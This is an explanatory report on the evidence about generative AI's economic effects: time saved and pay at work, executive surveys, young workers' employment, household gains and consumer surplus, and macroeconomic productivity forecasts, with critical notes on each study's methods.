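This may be the best sign in the payroll data that AI helps people who start behind, since a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge that a newcomer lacks. But starting a new job may instead be what leads people to use a chatbot, because they have more reason to ask for help. The 12-point figure is also a poor measure of AI's effect because it compares people who changed occupation with everyone who had a job at both dates, most of whom stayed put, and people often change jobs for better pay.

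### How much time AI saves and how much becomes pay

Chatbot users in the Danish survey saved about 3 per cent of their working hours on average. This estimate combines how often people said they used a chatbot with how much time they said it saved on the days they used it. Someone who uses one once a week and saves between 15 minutes and an hour counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or about 1.6 per cent of a 40-hour week.

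| Occupation | Users who report any time saved | Working hours saved | Users who report better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 90% | 6.1% | 70% |
| Software development | 84% | 5.6% | 53% |
| Human resources | 84% | 3.5% | 64% |
| Office clerks | 69% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Teaching | 64% | 0.7% | 32% |
| All 11 occupations | 76% | 3.0% | 53% |

These savings are much smaller than those in experiments, but the two are consistent. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent. Someone who spends an hour a week on such tasks would save 24 minutes, which is 1 per cent of a 40-hour week.

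Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the Danish study, estimated pass-through only into pay. They asked workers whether and by how much AI had changed their earnings, and compared the answers with the time each had saved. Only about 3 per cent of the time saving had become higher pay, or 7 per cent where the employer encouraged use. If 5 per cent were passed through, a clerk who earns £30,000 and saves 3 per cent of her time would be paid about £45 a year more.

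That estimate depends on workers' own judgement, because the payroll records cannot measure pass-through that precisely. The records do rule out a pay rise of about 3 per cent, which workers would have had if they had received the full value of a 3 per cent saving. But pay rarely rises one for one with productivity. A Swedish study that Humlum and Vestergaard cited found that workers received about 26 per cent of the gains in their own productivity. At that rate, a 3 per cent saving would raise pay by about 0.8 per cent, too little for the Danish study to detect. So the payroll evidence shows that workers did not receive the whole gain, but it does not show that AI is worse than other improvements at raising pay.

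### Where the saved time goes

Most workers say they fill the time AI saves them with more work. Among Danish users who saved time, 85 per cent spent some of it on other tasks and 29 per cent spent more time on the same tasks. Only 7 per cent took longer breaks and 6 per cent had more leisure. People may be reluctant to tell a survey that they are working less, so the true figures for breaks and leisure are probably higher. The value of the other tasks is also unclear. If a claims clerk finishes her letters early and tidies the shared files, her employer settles no more claims.

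Some of the new work exists only because of AI. About 8 per cent of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted them. Humlum and Vestergaard classed 35 per cent of the new tasks that involved AI as checking its output or making sure that its use followed the rules, and another 26 per cent as fitting it into existing work. Workers who saved more time were also more likely to have new tasks.

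AI also creates extra work for people who do not use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had more work because of chatbots, mainly from checking whether pupils had written their own homework. Comparing users with non-users cannot measure this extra work, because it affects the non-users.

The purpose of training may matter as well. In workplaces that offered training but did not encourage use, users were about 6 percentage points less likely to report any time saved than users whose employers did nothing. These workers' new tasks were more often about ethics and compliance, so much of the training may have aimed to prevent misuse. The comparison is not an experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI course will make people faster.

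Gains in quality can also fail to raise a company's revenue. Just over half of Danish users said AI had improved their work. If an insurance clerk writes clearer letters, customers benefit, but the insurer's revenue rises only if those customers stay longer or pay more.

Other parts of a firm can also hold up the gain. If a manager must approve every settlement, clerks who draft faster only lengthen the manager's queue. Similarly, the newest programming tools greatly increased the amount of code written but increased the number of projects much less. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that time saved on existing tasks may not raise output unless the employer reorganises the work. In their survey, benefits such as time saved and better quality were 10 to 40 per cent greater where the employer encouraged workers to use AI.

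Pay may not rise even when output does. Economic theory suggests that a worker who becomes faster through her own efforts should earn more, because she could take that ability to another employer. But many Danish workers took up chatbots without telling a manager, and it is hard to negotiate a raise by citing a tool that the boss has not approved. Some may also be content with the same pay for easier work. Or workers may overestimate the time they save, although they do not seem to overestimate the effect on their earnings, since 97.7 per cent of users said that AI had made no difference to them.

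### What executives say about their own firms

Company reports can fill part of the gap that the Danish payroll records leave, because executives know their firm's sales. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, and the share ranged from 59 per cent in Australia to 78 per cent in the United States.

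That figure covers many technologies besides chatbots, including robotics, self-driving vehicles and machine learning for processing data. Only 41 per cent of firms used language models to write text. The figure also gives large firms more weight than small ones in three of the four countries. A Census Bureau survey cited by the researchers found that 18 per cent of American businesses used AI in December 2025. Most businesses are small, which probably explains much of the difference.

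The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours in a typical week. Twenty-eight per cent did not use it at all, and 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. A separate survey of American employees found an average of 1.8 hours. Such light use is unlikely to transform a company's output, although a short request can save much more time than it takes to write.

Among executives, 89 per cent said that AI had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said that it had not changed the number of employees. The average gain in productivity over those three years was 0.29 per cent. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut their workforce by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, though 60 per cent expected no change in productivity. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase the number of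 jobs at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

The average past gain is a rough figure. The survey offered five answers, and the smallest positive one covered any increase of up to 5 per cent, which the researchers counted as 2.5 per cent. An executive who thought AI had added half a per cent may well have chosen "no impact". If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained half a per cent, the true average would be about 0.7 per cent.

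Executives' forecasts also deserve some caution. Yotzov and colleagues checked earlier forecasts of sales growth and found that a firm that predicted 10 percentage points more growth than another grew only about 5 points more. The forecasts are useful, but the most optimistic and pessimistic ones are too extreme. Forecasting the effect of AI alone is surely harder than forecasting total sales.

### Why American finance chiefs report larger gains

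Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, in almost the same weeks as the four-country survey. These executives put AI's effect on labour productivity at 1.8 per cent in 2025 alone and expected 3.0 per cent in 2026. In the four-country survey, 91 per cent of American firms reported no productivity effect over three years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helps to run both American surveys, so rival institutions do not explain the contrast.

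Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. Baslandze and colleagues asked how AI had changed output per worker, which lets a finance chief count faster reports and better decisions that have not yet brought in any money. They asked separately how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees. Subtracting the percentage change in employees from the percentage change in revenue gives a measure close to the change in sales per employee. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 per cent and cut its staff by 0.2 per cent, for example, the gain would be 1.2 per cent.

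| | Four-country executives: sales per employee | US finance chiefs: output per worker | US finance chiefs: revenue and headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain so far | 0.29% over three years | 1.8% in 2025 | 0.6% in 2025 |
| Firms with no gain so far | About nine in ten | At least half | At least three-quarters |
| Expected gain | 1.4% over three years (US firms 2.3%) | 3.0% in 2026 | 1.8% in 2026 |

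On the stricter measure, the 2025 gain in the survey of finance chiefs falls by two-thirds, and at least three-quarters of the firms had no gain. The two surveys' results are then similar, with most companies gaining nothing measurable and a minority gaining a few per cent.

A gain of 0.6 per cent in one year is still about twice what the four-country survey found over three. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, because Baslandze and colleagues added Nasdaq companies and Duke University alumni to their usual panel, and executives with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to respond. The expectations are harder to reconcile. Even on the stricter measure, the finance chiefs expected almost as large a gain in 2026 alone as the other American executives expected over three years. Both forecasts can be right only if AI brings almost no further gains after 2026.

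Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue lags behind real improvements. Their evidence is that, in each sector, the gain in output per worker that finance chiefs reported for 2025 roughly matched the gain they expected to see in revenue and headcount in 2026. This is weak support, because both numbers come from the same people and the second is a forecast. The gains may reach revenue late, or they may go into checking, quality and slack, as some seem to in Denmark. Actual revenue for 2026 would help settle the question.

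High-skill services and finance gained most. On the stricter measure, finance firms gained about 0.8 per cent in 2025, compared with roughly 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Firms in finance and high-skill services expected gains of more than 2 per cent in 2026. For now, the gains from AI seem largest in sectors that already employ highly educated people. This fits the "lock-in" scenario between sectors, even if weaker workers gain more than stronger ones within a firm.

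Among firms that spent anything on AI in 2025, those that spent more did not report clearly larger gains than those that spent less, although they expected to in 2026. Cheap access may explain this, since small firms put about two-thirds of their AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, and the typical small firm planned to spend only $12,500 in 2026. Small firms expected AI to increase their staff slightly, while large ones expected it to cut theirs by 0.7 per cent.

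The firms with the largest revenue gains used AI to develop products or reach customers, not to cut costs. These gains benefit the firms but do not necessarily make the economy more productive. If one insurer uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from another, its revenue per employee rises and its rival's falls, but total insurance sales stay the same.

Only the British part of the four-country survey has comparable earlier answers, and it shows quick change. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of firms that used AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The productivity gain they expected over the next three years rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. The researchers plan to repeat all four surveys twice a year from 2026. The answers so far date from January 2026 at the latest, before the releases of GPT-5.6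 and GPT-6.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Surveys of employees leave out people who never get a job, yet AI may affect them most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their 2025 paper, which used records from the payroll company ADP, put the relative fall at 16 per cent.

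Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark across 11 occupations, including software development, law and marketing, but firms' adoption of AI does not explain it. The share of staff aged 22 to 25 changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, and the estimate rules out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged use, so even if all of them had cut their share of young staff by the full third of a point, that would explain only 0.14 points of the overall fall of about 0.6 points.

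The Danish and American results may both be right, because the researchers compared different things. The American team compared occupations by how much AI could affect them, while Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces by whether they encouraged its use. A company might stop hiring junior programmers because it expects AI to do their work soon, whether or not its current staff use chatbots. Then young people would lose jobs at both kinds of Danish workplace, and comparing the two would not reveal the losses. The decline in young people's jobs could also have a cause other than AI, such as a weaker economy. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues titled *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

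The French evidence falls in between. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This pattern would be expected first if firms were adjusting by hiring less instead of dismissing people. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce said that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If they are right, existing staff may keep their jobs and their pay, as the Danish workers did, while people looking for their first job find fewer openings.

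## Time saved and value gained at home

Payroll and company records cover only people's jobs, but nearly three-quarters of the messages on ChatGPT's personal plans in mid-2025 were not about work. If a woman plans a holiday with a chatbot in ten minutes instead of an hour, she saves time, but her pay stays the same, and so does gross domestic product (GDP), which mostly measures what people and firms sell. Economists have tried to measure such gains by tracking what households do online and by asking people how much money they would want to give up AI.

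### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences. Comscore gives households free software or other rewards for letting it record the sites they visit on a home computer. The records don't include browsing on phones. They cover more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and the main estimates use 42,886 of those households.

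An OpenAI model sorted 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites are those for unpaid chores, broadly defined to include shopping, studying and job-hunting. Facebook counts as leisure and YouTube as mixed. Google, which accounted for a quarter of all time on productive sites, counts as productive even when someone is looking for cat videos, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out.

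Simply comparing adopters with other households could mislead. Someone who loses a job may start writing cover letters with ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites, without the first causing the second. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted adoption from browsing habits before ChatGPT's launch, using the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. Among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, those one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 per cent more.

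This method, called an *instrumental variable*, attributes the whole 4 per cent to the 2.5 extra adopters per hundred households. Dividing 0.038 by 0.025 gives about 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, which means adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to roughly 4.5 times its previous level.

| Effect of adopting ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024 | Simple comparison | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| All browsing | Up 66% | 3.5 times as much |
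| Leisure sites | Up 48% | 4.5 times as much |
| Productive sites | Up 71% | No clear change |
| Leisure share of browsing | Slightly down | Up 31 points |
| Productive share of browsing | Up 1 point | Down 21 points |

The two methods give different results on whether adopters shifted towards chores or towards leisure, so the main finding depends on the instrument. The instrument is valid only if browsing habits in 2021 affected later leisure browsing solely through ChatGPT. Even a small violation of this assumption matters, because the method divides by 0.025, which multiplies any error by forty. If one of the four percentage points had another cause, the estimate would fall from 4.5 times to about three times.

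The extra leisure could have another cause. Many of the sites that ChatGPT could replace were for schoolwork, and a student who finished a course by 2024 might play more games even without a chatbot. Blank and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting for the types of site each household visited. They also found no difference in trends in the year before ChatGPT's launch, and the extra leisure appeared mainly in 2024, not in the first months after launch, when few households had adopted it. This evidence reasonably supports an effect of some kind.

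However, the estimates are very imprecise. The increase in leisure browsing could plausibly range from 10 per cent to 18-fold. Productive browsing showed no clear change, but it could have fallen by almost two-thirds or nearly tripled. The shift in shares is much better established.

### From more leisure to a productivity gain

Blank and colleagues conclude that people became faster at chores, even though they spent just as long on them, by estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT. People spend more time online when it rains, so the researchers used rainfall to see how people divide extra time online. When total browsing rises by 1 per cent, leisure browsing rises by about 1.37 per cent and productive browsing by 0.93 per cent. Without ChatGPT, productive browsing should therefore grow about two-thirds as fast as leisure browsing.

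Suppose a household spends 10 hours a month on leisure sites and 10 on chores. After it adopts ChatGPT, its leisure browsing rises to 45 hours. The rainfall pattern implies chores should rise to about 28 hours, but they stay at about 10. Blank and colleagues attribute the gap to ChatGPT making chores more efficient, by up to 176 per cent.

The crucial assumption is that ChatGPT changed how quickly people do chores, not how much they enjoy being online. A household that came to like computer games more would also spend more time on leisure and the same time on chores, without becoming more efficient. The researchers could not observe how many chores anyone finished, but they found that 80 per cent of browsing in the half-hours around ChatGPT use was on productive sites, compared with about 55 per cent for similar households that never used it. This is good evidence of what people used ChatGPT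 for, but it does not establish that they finished sooner.

The extra leisure hours also can't have come from chores, because time on chores did not fall. They must have come from time outside the records, perhaps from phones, television or sleep. In a November 2025 draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) had found that productive browsing *fell*, which would better fit the idea of saved time. That draft used a different period to measure earlier habits, so the result may be sensitive to such choices.

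The size of the gain is even less certain, because 176 per cent is not the efficiency gain itself. The researchers' model gives

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 1.01

where δ (delta) is the efficiency gain and η (eta) measures how far a household responds to faster chores by doing more of them. On a logarithmic scale, 1.01 corresponds to 176 per cent, so that figure equals δ only if η is zero, meaning that the household wants a fixed amount done however quick it becomes. But the researchers' preferred setting puts η at about 0.84. A household like that uses most of the time it saves to do more chores, so it would have to become about 500 times as efficient to produce the same browsing pattern. Their lower figure of 76 per cent assumes that ChatGPT also improves leisure, by half as much, and it implies that chores became about 32 times as efficient.

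Blank and colleagues label the figures "scaled" in their detailed results but present them as plain efficiency gains in the introduction. Under other settings they considered possible, the scaled figure falls as low as 1 per cent. It is not plausible that a chatbot makes planning a holiday 500 times as fast, so either the leisure estimate is far too high or the model does not describe these households. People probably save time on chores with ChatGPT, but we can't tell how much from the browsing records.

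### Who adopted ChatGPT at home

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Lower-income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Higher-income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Youngest group | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Oldest group | 6.3% | 10.6% |

The gap in ChatGPT use between higher- and lower-income households grew from 4.9 percentage points in late 2023 to 7.0 a year later, which Blank and colleagues describe as a widening divide. But use grew faster in percentage terms among lower-income households. Higher-income households were 1.7 times as likely to have used ChatGPT in late 2023 and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The age gap did not narrow by either measure. The poorest households did not fit the income pattern, probably because they include many students and recent graduates.

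These differences concern who uses ChatGPT, not how much each user gains. When the researchers estimated the effect separately by income, they found that leisure browsing rose about ninety-fold in low-income households that adopted ChatGPT. That is hardly credible and suggests the method is unreliable for smaller groups. Leisure's share of browsing rose by 26 to 41 percentage points in all three income groups, with no clear difference between them.

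### What people would accept to give up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of AI to its users by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. Refusing $100 implies that AI is worth at least $100 a month more to that person than they pay for it. Economists call this difference *consumer surplus*.

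The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each sum and calculated the average value from the area under the curve. They multiplied that average by the number of American users aged 18 to 64. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimates with results for July 2026.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 | Slightly below March |
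| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | Not comparable here |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million | More than in March |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The total consumer surplus rose by 58 per cent in a year. Until March, most of the growth came from users valuing AI more, perhaps because the models had improved or people had found more uses for them. After March, it came entirely from new users. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier put the surplus at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four large AI companies, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

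Frequency of use predicted value better than anything else. After adjusting for other differences, the median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work, and only $2.90 higher for those with a paid subscription.

The value is highly concentrated. Half of users would give up AI for less than $11.48 a month, so that half can account for at most 5 per cent of the total. Another 12 per cent refused even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. The total therefore depends heavily on this small group, and on whether they would really turn down $500.

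### How far to trust the stated values

Nobody in the survey received money or lost access to AI, so some people may have refused the hypothetical $500 because the offer seemed suspicious or the question annoyed them, and might well accept real cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it should affect each survey similarly, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level. They also note that the $500 cap makes their total too low if people who refused that amount value AI at much more.

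The respondents may also have been unusually keen users. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and a quarter had an AI subscription that they or their employer paid for. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records of 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9 per cent of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers' subscriptions explain part of the difference, but probably not all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the number of users from a separate survey, but this does not correct for heavier users within their own sample.

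Free versions may already give people most of what they want, so the low share of paying customers does not show that AI is worth little. Egan and colleagues also found that customers are sensitive to price and see rival services as increasingly close substitutes. If that continues, competition should let users keep much of the value.

### Do these gains count as economic outcomes?

Gains at home count toward whether people are better off, since economists treat an hour freed from chores as a benefit whether or not anyone pays for it. But that hour does not raise output per hour worked, and consumer surplus is not income people can spend. GDP might not change even if free chatbots made every American's evenings easier.

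Time saved at home could raise output later if people used it to learn or find better jobs. In Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?* (2026), Michael Blank said he saw little sign of this. Among adopters, the share of browsing on education sites rose by 5 points and the share on job-search sites fell by 2, but both changes could be due to chance.

The $172 billion also includes value from AI used at work, since almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs and the question asked them to give up every AI tool. A programmer who refuses $500 to give up AI may be thinking mainly of work. Adding this total to estimates of productivity gains at work would count some of the same benefits twice.

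The benefits are probably spread more evenly between income groups at home than at work. Higher-income households were 1.5 times as likely as lower-income ones to have tried ChatGPT at home, while the best-paid workers were almost four times as likely as lower earners to use AI daily in their jobs. These are different measures from different years, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern makes sense because people don't need an employer's permission or a desk job to use a chatbot at home.

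Among people who use AI, the value they get from it is only weakly related to income, and college education makes no clear difference. Since $50 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, equal dollar values may mean that poorer users benefit more. However, the gains vary widely between individuals, and people who do not use AI get none of this value directly.

### Is more leisure browsing a benefit?

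The standard argument that more leisure makes people better off because they choose it is less convincing when the extra time goes to websites designed to hold attention. Games took up about 10 percentage points more of adopters' browsing. The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group, describes an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues in which students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok, yet many users wished the platforms did not exist. Students may pay mainly to avoid missing out while their friends are there, in which case the price they would pay is a poor guide to whether they are better off.

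AI may have similar hidden downsides. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Researchers paid some to stop using AI for two weeks and others to stop for one day. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable, although 84 per cent of the participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productive purposes. All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to people who are more attached to it. Even so, it is a direct reason to doubt that users' asking prices capture all the effects of AI on their lives, because people may not know that they would see more of their friends without it.

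Longer hours at work may also offset time saved at home. Jiang, Park and colleagues found that people in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. A worker might finish her household paperwork sooner and spend the saved time answering work emails.

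## Models of the gain to the whole economy

Most of what people gain from AI at home isn't counted in GDP, so forecasts of national output cover only paid work. Because economists can't run an experiment on a whole economy, they scale up the savings found in small studies, using a rule that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

According to Hulten's theorem, when one activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly that activity's share of all costs multiplied by the percentage saving. Suppose writing letters to customers accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs, and AI cuts the cost of each letter by a tenth. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 per cent fewer resources, and use the freed workers and machines to produce something else.

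The rule is accurate only if the saving is small, prices reflect costs, and the workers it frees find equally valuable work. To apply it to AI, economists need to know which tasks AI can help with, how many of those it will actually do, and how much it saves on each.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) set the benchmark for later forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first circulated it in 2024. He assumed that 20 per cent of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27 per cent. Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4 per cent. The gain in total factor productivity is therefore 4.6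 per cent of 14.4 per cent, or 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, in which the right decision depends on a lot of context, his estimate fell to just over half a per cent.

Acemoglu's inputs are now old, and one was a doubtful fit from the start. The 27 per cent is the average of two results, 40 per cent from Noy and Zhang's writing tasks and 14 per cent from an early version of the study of support agents, who used an assistant that ran on GPT-3. The 23 per cent, his share of tasks worth doing with AI, comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. A firm that wants such a system usually has to pay for a custom one, whereas a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. The true share is therefore probably higher than he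 assumed.

The assumed saving per task may be too high, however. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments, 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, and generally smaller gains when researchers observed firms that had adopted AI. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

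A rough comparison with the Danish survey suggests that AI will save more working time than Acemoglu forecast. His figures imply a saving of about 1.2 per cent of all working time by the mid-2030s. In late 2024, Danish chatbot users in occupations that account for a fifth of the country's work estimated that they were already saving about 3 per cent of their hours, though this is a measure of time, not output. If only half the workers in those occupations used chatbots, the saving was 0.3 per cent of all Danish hours, or a quarter of Acemoglu's ten-year total after two years.

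Acemoglu has partly updated his view. In a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 per cent of work in the next ten years. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that he said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, though firms were still slow to use them in production.

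### Why other estimates are higher

Also in 2024, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* presents the two calculations side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
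| Saving in labour cost on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most three times Acemoglu's, but the differences compound because the inputs are multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies, and estimated that it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s.

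Cunningham (2025) collected the main forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. They include work from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the European Central Bank (ECB), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the bank Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI.

| Forecast | What it covers | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity, US | 0.07 points |
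| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Productivity and GDP, US | 0.15 points |
| OECD, 2024 | Total factor productivity, US | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| ECB, 2025 | Total factor productivity, euro area | About 0.3 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.68 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity, US | Just under 1.5 points |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | World output | Total growth of 30% a year by 2035 |

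The rows are not strictly comparable. Firms that become more productive tend to buy more equipment, which raises output per hour further, so Aghion and Bunel multiply a gain in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity. Epoch AI's figure comes from a model run with its default settings. Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he did not personally expect 30 per cent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

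*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. It uses experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to estimate how much larger the gains become as models grow. It replaces Acemoglu's cost saving of 27 per cent with an average productivity gain of 175 per cent, but a cost saving cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone whose productivity rises by 175 per cent gets 2.75 times as much done in an hour, and so needs 64 per cent less time per task. With 64 in place of 175 and everything else unchanged, the forecast falls to about 7 per cent.

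In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 instead of defending one forecast. They assign no probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
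| Fall in cost when it is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total factor productivity by 2030 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP by 2030 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In every scenario, GDP grows by more than twice as much as total factor productivity, because firms add computers and other capital to do the automated work. The owners of that capital take much of the gain. In the substantial scenario, the average wage ends up 1.9 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 5.5 per cent if capital were plentiful enough to keep its return unchanged.

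In the extreme scenario, wages in office, sales, professional and management jobs end up 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, while wages in all other jobs, such as construction, end up 34 per cent higher. Unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone within each group is equally skilled, so their scenarios can't show whether AI narrows or widens gaps between co-workers.

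Better information about AI's progress may not bring these forecasts together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve.

### An estimate from Claude's conversations

Records of how people use AI can replace some of the guesswork about tasks. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used a million conversations on Claude.ai from November 2025 and a million records from firms that build Claude into their own software. For each common task, they compared the time a person would need with and without AI. They then applied Hulten's theorem to the time savings and estimated that wide use of the models then available would raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage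 points for ten years.

They then multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate at it, because Claude sometimes fails. They also allowed for tasks that can't replace one another. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same number of hours in the classroom.

| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Claude.ai | Firms' own software |
|---|---|---|
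| No correction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Corrected for tasks that can't replace one another | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both corrections | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even one extra point a year would return American productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

The correction for failures is probably too small. It assumes that a failed attempt wastes no time, but the user has spent time on it and still has to do the work. Suppose AI saves 30 minutes in the 70 per cent of attempts that succeed and wastes 10 minutes in the rest. The correction gives an average saving of 21 minutes, but the true average is 18.

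A more serious weakness is the choice of which tasks to count. Appel and colleagues included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year. The choice of cut-off changes the estimate more than both corrections together. A task that is rare in Claude's records may be one that millions of people will soon do with AI or one that a few enthusiasts tried once, and the count doesn't show which.

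The estimate also assumes that AI spreads widely among the people who do each task, but the surveys show that adoption, and especially depth of use, is still low and uneven.

### A worked example

A simple formula can show how much depends on who uses AI and how deeply. For each group of workers, the gain is

wage-bill share × exposure × adoption × depth × saving × pass-through

The wage-bill share is the group's share of all pay. All the numbers below are invented.

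| | High-skill workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wage bill | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Exposure: share of their work that AI could help with | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Adoption: share of them who use it | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Depth: share of suitable work they do with it | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Saving: share of time saved on that work | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Pass-through: share of saved time that becomes output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
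| Gain for the economy | 0.65% | 0.09% |

The total gain is a one-off rise of 0.74 per cent in the level of labour productivity. High-skill workers produce 88 per cent of it, even though other workers save far more time each time they use AI. If labour receives 60 per cent of national income, total factor productivity rises by about 0.44 per cent.

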